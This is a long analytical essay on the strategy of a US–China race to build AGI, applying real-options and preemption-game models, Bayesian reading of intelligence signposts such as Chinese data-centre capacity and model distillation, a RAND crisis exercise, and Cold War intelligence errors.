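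Winter and Bullock's proposals mainly give the government an option to regulate, whereas the American hedge is an option to speed up. Trained staff and secure laboratories would help with either. Winter and Bullock do not advocate a government-run crash programme, but they say one would go better if officials had prepared for it.

### Pausing to do safety research

In the dam example, the botanists finish their work whether or not the planner waits. Safety research is different because laboratories have to do it themselves and it may not succeed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. The regulator in the model does not know how much protection a month of safety research provides.

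A pause gives the laboratory time to make later models safer. But the model it already has remains in use and could still cause a catastrophe. If development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, the danger avoided per month of a short pause is

mA − w,

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. If the laboratory learns nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

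Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Strict safety rules reduce that chance to 40%. Gan represents those rules as a one-year pause at the start, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to reach 40%. These are one group's judgments, and some other forecasts of the danger are far lower.

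With these numbers, a pause is most valuable at the beginning, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. Just before month 16, pausing starts to do more harm than good. The option to stop is therefore worth using only until then, and a government that waited for unmistakable evidence of danger could act too late.

A one-year pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the laboratory moves the computing power it had been using to build stronger AI into safety research. Pausing later can be better, but in Gan's examples it helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value as AI advances.

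A pause that teaches the laboratory nothing can still reduce risk if computing power keeps growing in the meantime, because the laboratory can later spend less time at each of the most dangerous stages. In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises that chance. The benefit also depends on the assumption that rapid progress does not make each step more dangerous, which many people who worry about racing would reject.

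Slowing down without pausing can raise the chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power used to build stronger AI from 50% to 7.7% raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main example, no policy can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, a laboratory can keep them by spending a year entirely on safety research, then developing AI at the original pace while still using all its spare computing power for safety. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value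 of five years of AI services. Gan does not determine whether any policy can keep both promises between 57% and 69%.

American restraint could fail even if officials were right about China. If China were far behind, the United States might be able to pause for a year without losing its lead, but the pause would achieve little if safety research made little progress. The government could better judge whether the option to pause is worth keeping by first testing how much that research reduces the danger.

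## How the fear of being overtaken reduces the value of waiting

A firm that waits until a project is worth twice what it costs is assuming that nobody else will take the project first. The United States can assume the same about AGI only if it has no serious rival. Economists call it preemption when someone acts early because a rival might otherwise act first. How much the threat of preemption reduces the value of waiting depends on how sure each side is that the other will move, and on what happens to the side that comes second.

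### Rivals who know each other

Suppose two firms could each install a new machine whose price falls every year. A firm with no rival would wait until year 10, when the machine would be worth 50 points to it. With a rival, the first firm to install the machine wins most of the customers, and the other gets 20 points. Both want to be first in year 10, so each has a reason to move in year 9 instead, and then in year 8. This continues back to the year when the machine is so expensive that going first is worth only 20 points, the same as going second. The firm that goes first then gets 30 points less than it would have by waiting until year 10 without a rival.

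Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' payoffs in this way, though the result does not hold in general for larger groups. They also found an exception when a firm gains little by going first, in which case both can wait and adopt the technology at the late date that suits them best. For example, if each firm would get 45 points by waiting until year 12 and could never get more than 40 by going first, neither has a reason to move early.

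### A rival whose costs are unknown

In that game each firm knows everything about the other. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (Lambrecht and Perraudin, 1999; published in a journal in 2003) studies firms that know their own costs but have only a range of estimates for their rival's. A rival with low costs would invest sooner than one with high costs. The first firm to invest takes the whole market.

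The best plan is again to choose a target value and invest when the project reaches it. The target is now

V* = [(b + h)/(b + h − 1)] × I,

where I is the cost of the project and b is the same number as in the lone investor's rule. The new term, h, measures the threat from the rival. It is roughly the percentage chance that a rival who has not yet moved will do so while the project's value rises by 1%. With b at 2, the targets are:

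| Threat from the rival (h) | Target, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.14 |
| Extremely large | 1.00 |

At the bottom of the table, the firm invests as soon as the project breaks even, as two identical firms with full information about each other would. A firm that is uncertain about its rival waits for the project to be worth more than that. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's own calculations, a lone firm waits until the project is worth 1.56 times its cost. A firm that is very unsure of its rival's costs waits until 1.30, and one that can estimate them closely waits only until 1.04. The average firm is worth 30% of what it would be worth under cooperation when firms are very unsure of each other's costs, and 4% when they can estimate them closely.

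A firm also learns from a rival's decision not to invest, but only when the project's value reaches a new high. If a low-cost rival would have invested at that value and the rival hasn't, its costs must be higher. The firm is then more likely to invest first, so its option is worth more. The value at which it plans to invest stays the same, because it already planned to invest at that value if the rival had not done so by then.

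Chinese restraint while AGI looked remote is weak evidence about China's intent. It becomes better evidence if it continues after a major advance, when a determined rival would have sped up, provided that the United States would have noticed the speed-up.

### A rival who may not exist

American planners are unsure whether China is pursuing AGI. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, study a problem close to this one. Two potential competitors enter secretly at random times, and neither learns that the other is present until the other moves and ends the game. This secrecy tends to preserve some of the value that open competition would destroy. The intensity of competition does not simply rise or fall over time. This makes sense because a rival has had longer to appear as time passes, but the fact that it has not yet moved suggests that it has not appeared.

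Lambrecht and Perraudin's formula can show how much this doubt matters. Suppose that b is 2, that there is a 50% chance that China is a contender, and that a contender poses a threat of 6 once the project's value covers its cost. If the value then rises by 20% and China does not move, the chance that it is a contender falls to 25%. Under these assumptions, the United States should plan to wait until the project is worth about 1.89 times its cost. That is nearly as long as it would wait with no rival, and much longer than if China were certainly a contender, when it should wait only until the project is worth 1.14 times its cost.

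The target is so high because a real contender would almost certainly have moved first. In effect, the United States plans for the case in which there is no contender and gives up on beating one if it exists. This is reasonable because the loser in this game gains nothing but is not harmed either. If coming second did as much damage as the whole project costs, the United States should act as soon as the project breaks even. Preparations that limit the damage of coming second therefore make it safer to wait.

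### "The Suicide Region"

In *The Suicide Region* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan starts from the opposite assumption, that coming second in AGI would be disastrous. Tan models two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. V is the value of a safe AGI and I is the cost of deploying it. The probability that the system is safe, π, rises with each year of safety research, but by less each time. If one year of research gave a 50% chance of safety, two years would give 75%. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D, whichever one deployed it. The second country to deploy receives a share S of the benefits, and Tan expects S to be close to zero.

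The expected payoffs are

going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

being second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a country compares them, that loss cancels out, and going first is better whenever V is above

I/[(1 − 2S)π].

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. It does affect whether deployment is worth doing at all. Going first has a positive expected payoff only when V is above

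[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, a country expects to lose by deploying AGI but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

For a numerical example, separate from the one based on RAND's payoffs, let V be 100, I be 10, π be 0.8 and S be zero. The table shows the effect of making the catastrophe twice as bad.

| | D = 500 | D = 1,000 |
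|---|---|---|
| Payoff from going first | −30 | −130 |
| Payoff from being second | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |
| V at which going first beats being second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V at which going first breaks even | 137.5 | 262.5 |

Doubling D leaves the advantage of going first at 70 but almost doubles the upper threshold, which widens the range of values at which both countries would rather deploy a losing technology than let the other do it. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds back survives. In that case, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive, because the destruction happens only if the attacker decides to strike.

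The pressure to hurry is even stronger if each government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, although at least one of them must be wrong. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sets it equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If Americans think their system has an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese one only 60%, the premium is 100 points when D is 500 and 200 when D is 1,000. Because the premium grows with D, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

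### Tan's remedies

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. The proposed remedies would change them.

One remedy is to make whoever deploys first put up a large deposit and lose it if the system is unsafe. The first country alone would bear that loss, so it would not cancel out as the shared loss from a catastrophe does. The December 2025 paper's formula for the deposit gives zero in a winner-takes-all race, which cannot be right. A May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the deposit at 2D because each of the two countries would lose D in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but points out that smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

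The revision also proposes that a developer forfeit the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit could then be smaller because the developer would be certain to lose it. In the example, a certain loss of 200 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 1,000. A regulator could demand such deposits from companies, but no authority could collect one from the American or Chinese government.

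Another remedy is to share the benefits, for instance through a treaty that gives the second country part of the winner's gains. In the example, that share would have to be about 48% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries together. A winner might be reluctant to give up nearly half of its gains, and if AGI brought it lasting dominance, nobody could force it to share them.

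Tan also expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to have little effect by itself. It would raise estimates of D, but D cancels out, and it could even speed up a country that trusted only its own safety work.

### Whether restraint can prevent the catastrophe

In the RAND model, by contrast, a higher shared cost of racing favours cooperation. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Countries in the RAND model choose before a race begins, while those in Tan's model are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

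The value of waiting depends on whether a country can avoid the catastrophe by holding back. Tan compares going first with being second, but somebody deploys AGI in both cases. If neither country deploys it, each gets zero in the example, which is better than the −30 from going first. A country that was sure its rival would wait should therefore wait too.

Let q be the probability that China will deploy if the United States does not. When S is zero, the United States should go first only if

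πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

If q is one, the right side is zero and the catastrophe drops out, as Tan found. If China might hold back, part of the catastrophe stays in the calculation. The United States should then deploy only if q is above 30% when D is 500, or above 65% when D is 1,000, so a greater danger is now a reason for more caution. This is the same kind of threshold that RAND's payoffs produced, with πV − I in place of the gain from racing and (1 − π)D in place of the added danger. It also gives a reason to doubt that warning shots would fail, because a disaster that frightened both governments would raise the threshold and might lower q.

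A further complication favours Tan. If both countries know that V will eventually rise above 137.5, they know that one of them will then profit by deploying. The other will want to deploy just before that, and repeated attempts to move first can bring deployment forward to the point where V is only 12.5, as in the game with the machines. Mutual waiting is much safer if deployment will never be worthwhile, or if both countries expect an enforceable agreement before it is. A larger D helps here too, because V has to rise further before either country is tempted to deploy first.

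In most of the models that economists published in 2026, a developer can reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. If the danger is great enough, pausing leaves the leader better off even against a rival that never slows down. In one of their examples with a moderate danger, slowing down against such a rival gives the leader a payoff only 1.5% lower than racing does. A company or country that is behind cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, because the most advanced system is not its own, so American restraint is worth more while America leads.

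Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly support Tan. Firms in their model also race for a prize with a negative expected value, but only when the market is above a critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that size. They find that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer would improve matters in some circumstances.

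### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring the harm to others. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. The main example again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

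Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, which gives it one reason to go too fast. Gan finds that this and ordinary impatience explain less than a tenth of the pressure to race at that speed. If the laboratories gained nothing by arriving first, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule would close. Gan also does the calculation in the opposite order, first making each laboratory count all the danger it adds, and averages the two results. On average, the gain from arriving first accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

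These figures support Tan's view that the prize drives the race, but they are not independent evidence for it. Gan assumes that competing laboratories devote half their computing power to stronger AI, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest would be strong enough to have that effect.

Gan's laboratories take some account of danger, because each can lower the risk a little by slowing down. But one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Safety rules that don't limit speed also achieve less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the pace of development, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Even making every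 laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

### If China is not a contender

Tan's model represents Chinese intent with q, the probability that China deploys AGI if the United States does not. If China is certain to do so, the United States should go first once V exceeds 12.5. If China is not a contender, q is zero and going first only breaks even when V reaches 137.5. A lone country that expected to learn more would wait longer still, until V reached 275 under the lone investor's rule with b at 2. Without a rival, most of the case for hurrying therefore disappears and waiting regains its value.

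The same is true for a while if China wants AGI but is far from having it. Tan expects that as long as reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy soon, a leader could ignore the competition and concentrate on safety. Near the end of the race, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed might launch an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each firm decides when to stop advancing for good. If a firm quickly learns that its rival has stopped, it gains little from having held out longer, so fast monitoring limits how far the race can go. However, each step in their race adds only a little profit, while the danger Tan describes is greatest when one more step wins everything.

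American companies would still compete with each other if China dropped out of the race. But the US government could impose a common rule on them without China's agreement, and in Gan's example that rule turns 18 months into 69. If China is a contender, the same rule doesn't cover at least one competitor, so it looks more like a single laboratory holding back.

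## Warning signs, and what to do when they appear

An American hedge is worthwhile only if somebody notices in time that China has started to race. Planners can choose signposts and triggers in advance. A signpost is something they monitor to learn whether China is racing, such as the number of AI chips in China's largest data centre. A trigger is the level at which they begin a prepared response. For example, the government might start securing extra sites and electricity once that data centre reached a quarter of the capacity of the largest American one.

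If officials set the trigger in advance, they won't have to argue about what counts as a warning sign when they are already alarmed. But an automatic trigger could start a race in response to a false alarm, and China would know from a published one how far it could go without a response. Having the trigger start a review with a short deadline is safer but delays any response.

Warning time is the period between noticing a signpost and the last moment a response would still be useful. It has to be longer than the response takes to carry out. In the earlier illustration, AGI arrived 24 months after China accelerated, and the hedge stopped being worthwhile if the United States took more than 15 months to speed up. If connecting the electricity and pooling the chips takes ten months, the United States has five months to notice what China is doing and agree on what it means. Finishing the substations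 a month sooner would therefore help as much as getting the intelligence a month sooner.

### How far a signal should move the odds

Suppose American analysts are sure that China is at least at the baseline pace, and put the chance that it is accelerating at 20%. They watch for a signal that appears in 80% of the cases in which China is accelerating and in 20% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

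new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if China accelerates ÷ chance of the signal if it does not)

A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The signal is four times as likely if China is accelerating, so seeing it makes the odds even, a probability of 50%. A second, independent signal of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the probability to 80%. With the running example's payoffs, each policy then scores on average:

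| Evidence | Chance that China accelerates | US baseline | US hedge | US accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | **63.6** | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| One signal | 50% | 54.0 | **56.5** | 56.0 |
| Two independent signals | 80% | 44.4 | 50.2 | **52.4** |

One signal raises the probability that China is pursuing AGI above 27%, the break-even point at which the best policy changes from the baseline to the hedge. A second signal raises it above 56%, where the best policy changes to racing.

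A signal with 80% accuracy leaves the analysts only 50% sure that China is accelerating. In 100 such situations, China would be accelerating in 20, and 16 of those would produce the signal. China would be at baseline in the other 80, and 16 of those would also produce the signal, so half of all signals would be false alarms.

With a threat this unlikely, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. If the signal appeared whenever China was accelerating, instead of 80% of the time, seeing it would raise the probability that China was accelerating to 56%. If the detection rate stayed at 80% but the signal appeared in only 10% of the cases in which China was not accelerating, instead of 20%, that probability would rise to 67%.

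Failing to find a signal is also evidence. If analysts look for the first signal and don't find it, the probability of Chinese acceleration falls from 20% to about 6%. If they find the first but not the second, the probability returns to 20%, and the hedge is no longer worthwhile. If an intelligence agency reports the signals it finds but not the ones it looked for and didn't find, its readers will be too worried.

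### Signals that share a source

Now suppose the second report comes from the same informant as the first, or two agencies have read the same intercepted message. The second report adds nothing, so the probability stays at 50%, but an official who treated the reports as independent would raise it to 80% and start racing. With five reports copied from one source, the same mistake would make Chinese acceleration look more than 99% likely.

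Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the second report may merely repeat the first, and is otherwise independent. If the chance of repetition is one half, two reports raise the probability to 60%, just enough to justify racing. If that chance is above about 69%, the hedge remains the best policy. Racing by mistake loses little on average, since at a probability of 50% it scores only half a point less than the hedge. But if China turns out to be at baseline, racing scores 5 points less.

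Signals can also be connected because they share a cause. A campaign to spread AI through Chinese industry would produce both new data centres and new state funding, even if nobody in Beijing wanted AGI. Analysts who already know about the data centres should therefore ask how surprising the funding would be if China were not racing to build AGI. If it would not be very surprising, it should hardly change their minds.

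### What to watch

A useful signpost appears early, is visible from outside China and is hard to fake. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three criteria, and the ratings below are judgments.

| Signpost | How early | How visible | How easily faked or misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Months to two years before the chips are running | High for large new buildings, low for rented or scattered chips | Hard to fake, but the chips may serve ordinary customers |
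| Large training runs | Weeks or months before a new model | Low until the model is released | Easy to hide or misreport |
| State funding | A year or more before results | High if published, low if secret | Easy to exaggerate; also fits industrial policy |
| Secrecy | Possibly years | Moderate, because outsiders notice silence slowly | Easy to imitate; companies also have commercial secrets |
| Talent | Months to years | Moderate | Costly to fake, because researchers must leave other work |

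Secrecy has been a warning sign before. In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred correctly that they were working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories now release many of their best models for anyone to download, so a sudden stop would be easy to see. But a company might also stop because it wanted to charge for its models.

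Training runs are the most direct evidence of an attempt at AGI and the hardest to observe. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or their difficulties, so the state of the competition usually stays hidden until some event exposes it. For example, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 revealed a much narrower gap between American and Chinese AI than many Americans had expected, but the work that narrowed it had been going on for some time.

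JPMorganChase recommends tracking leading indicators in seven areas: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security affairs. Changes in electricity supply, for example, get little publicity but may shape the competition years before any new test result. But most of the indicators would also move if China only wanted a modern economy, so they are more useful for estimating China's capabilities than its intentions.

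A combination of signs should count for more if it involves losses that China would have little reason to accept unless it were racing to build AGI. For example, if leading researchers left competing companies to work at one site, and the state took chips away from profitable cloud businesses to supply it, Chinese firms would lose revenue and staff. Few governments would impose those losses to make their factories more productive or to bluff Washington.

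### Chinese computing power in late 2026

Computing power is the signpost outsiders can measure best. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which the research group Epoch AI has studied using satellite photographs. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

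To reach this figure, Epoch's analysts counted the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat they could rem, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They ruled out rows of nearly identical buildings in the site's northern zone as places for powerful AI chips because those buildings had few cooling towers. To judge whether the other buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured blurs that meant the fans were turning. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

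The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, so a trigger set at a quarter would not have gone off. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Those two and Horinger together would have a little more than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

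The site's history shows how much warning satellites can give. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. But analysts can't tell from cleared land what will be built on it, and the cooling equipment that identifies an AI data centre arrives late. The first building was structurally complete less than four months before it was running. Another was nearly complete at the same time, apart from some cooling towers, but took about 15 months to start running. An analyst who waited for clear evidence would have had from less than four to about 15 months' notice, which might be too little for an American response that took ten months.

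The next building at Horinger should open in December 2026 and raise the site's total to about 104,000 H100-equivalents. Another should bring it to about 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI expects Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei's hardware will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia's.

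Advanced memory chips may give earlier warning than buildings, since Huawei needs them before it can fill a data centre. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A sudden increase in Huawei's memory supply would be worth watching, but it would not be enough by itself for China to catch up.

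Satellite photographs of China don't show the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China is getting round US sanctions through the cloud"), relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese users can access the equivalent of about a million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, and will be able to access 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, China has access to far more computing power abroad than at Horinger. Cloud companies' records would be a much better signpost for these chips than satellite photographs, and the chips' owners could cut off access if they noticed a dangerous project.

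The readings in late 2026 are better evidence of China's capability than of its intent. China would have built Horinger even if it wanted only useful commercial AI, so the site's existence should barely change the estimated probability that China is accelerating. Horinger's small size makes a sudden Chinese success less likely, unless rented chips or better methods make up the difference.

### The dispute over distillation

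Better methods may include distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. It lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's skills cheaply. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

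Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if America acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, complained in the state-run *Global Times* that the agencies had published no evidence. They also cited the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some prominent American developers do build products on China's open models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

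One part of the dispute is the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When White House officials made a similar charge in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the charges "political" and "reckless". Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but it might be enough for a final round of training on another model's answers. The dates therefore count against the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but they do not rule out some copying.

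Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September. This may not be independent confirmation of what the agencies said, because the agencies probably relied on American companies' records of who had used their models.

The most detailed public evidence that Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on this technique, called distillation,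 could stifle original work. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contained no instruction to distil American models.

Distillation clearly happens, but how much it matters is uncertain. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also thought it was not the only explanation.

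Distillation is weak evidence of intent, because a company that wanted a cheap customer-service model would copy American answers as readily as one that wanted AGI. But it affects how analysts should read other signposts. The American agencies argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, an analyst who accepted that figure would overestimate what a small Chinese project could achieve on its own.

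The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones may mislead for the same reason. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. A small gap could mean that China can overtake America, or only that it is good at following. They think the useful measure for a government considering restraint is how large the gap would be if America slowed down.

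### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has tested how people might respond to a much clearer warning. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, which Predd and colleagues used in their six runs, participants learn from American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In a second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed what it considers the AGI threshold and asks for direct government support.

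The exercise is one of a series that share a format, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a companion report on another scenario. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss possible responses and recommend one. RAND chooses participants for their careers and knowledge. By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, according to RAND's Girven.

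Participants in "Two Moonshots" first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, including the 12-month timetable. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

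Participants disagreed about the response even though the scenario had told them what China intended, because they were divided over how dangerous AGI was (c in the running example) and how much being first was worth (G). A trigger that depends only on China's behaviour will not settle that disagreement, so officials would have to agree before a crisis on both the signpost and the response. Participants in the companion scenario, a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls, asked for that kind of plan.

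Girven describes the Chinese plan as an announcement, but in the published findings participants learn of it from intelligence reports. A government might announce a huge programme to impress its public or frighten a rival, so a secret decision would be better evidence of intent, provided the intelligence was sound and China had not planted it.

Analysts could also check the claim against other signposts. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion, $200 billion would buy about 31 such sites, which would need more than three million of Huawei's 910C chips. By Epoch's estimate, Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. So a 12-month programme would have to rely on chips that China already had, rented abroad or smuggled in, or on a large improvement in methods. If analysts found no sign of any of these, they could reasonably believe that China had made the decision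 but doubt that it could finish in 12 months.

If the timetable were real, the hedge in the running example would be worthwhile only if the United States responded within seven and a half months. It could not finish in that time if it still had to clear land, so it would need to have prepared the sites beforehand.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know than of what they would do, because participants in a two-hour imaginary crisis do not face angry allies, falling markets or the possibility of a real war.

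### The missile gap, Soviet germ weapons and the Manhattan Project

Governments have misread warnings of this kind before. In the late 1950s, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force, an error known as the missile gap. The false alarm began with real signals. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence analysts secretly estimated that the Soviets would have their first missiles in service, up to ten of them, by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 within two or three years after that. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

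The tests proved that the Soviets could build a missile, but they would have carried out the same tests whether they planned to deploy ten or 500, and Khrushchev could have made the same boasts either way. Analysts needed a count of launch sites, but American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy flights combined. Because the missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, analysts could search along the railways. The declassified estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, down from 50 to 100 in an estimate three months earlier.

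The United States had already begun a large missile programme, and it kept going. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in place.

Washington made the opposite mistake about Soviet biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which used real pharmaceutical work as cover for weapons research. The research needed no missile silos and used much of the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

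One warning came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found the explanation plausible. The Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in 1984. But Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

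A search that finds nothing is weak evidence when the other side is good at hiding. In the updating example, failing to see a signal that appears in 80% of racing cases reduced the probability of acceleration from 20% to 6%. If China could hide well enough that the signal appeared in only 30% of those cases, the probability would fall only to 18%. AI software is easier to hide than a germ-weapons plant and has at least as many innocent uses. The largest data centres, like missile sites, are harder to hide, so analysts can be more confident that they have not missed one. Inspections and defectors matter more for software because photographs reveal little about it.

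The Manhattan Project was a hedge that continued after the original reason for it disappeared. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist, which showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and Truman announced that August that it had cost $2 billion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up.

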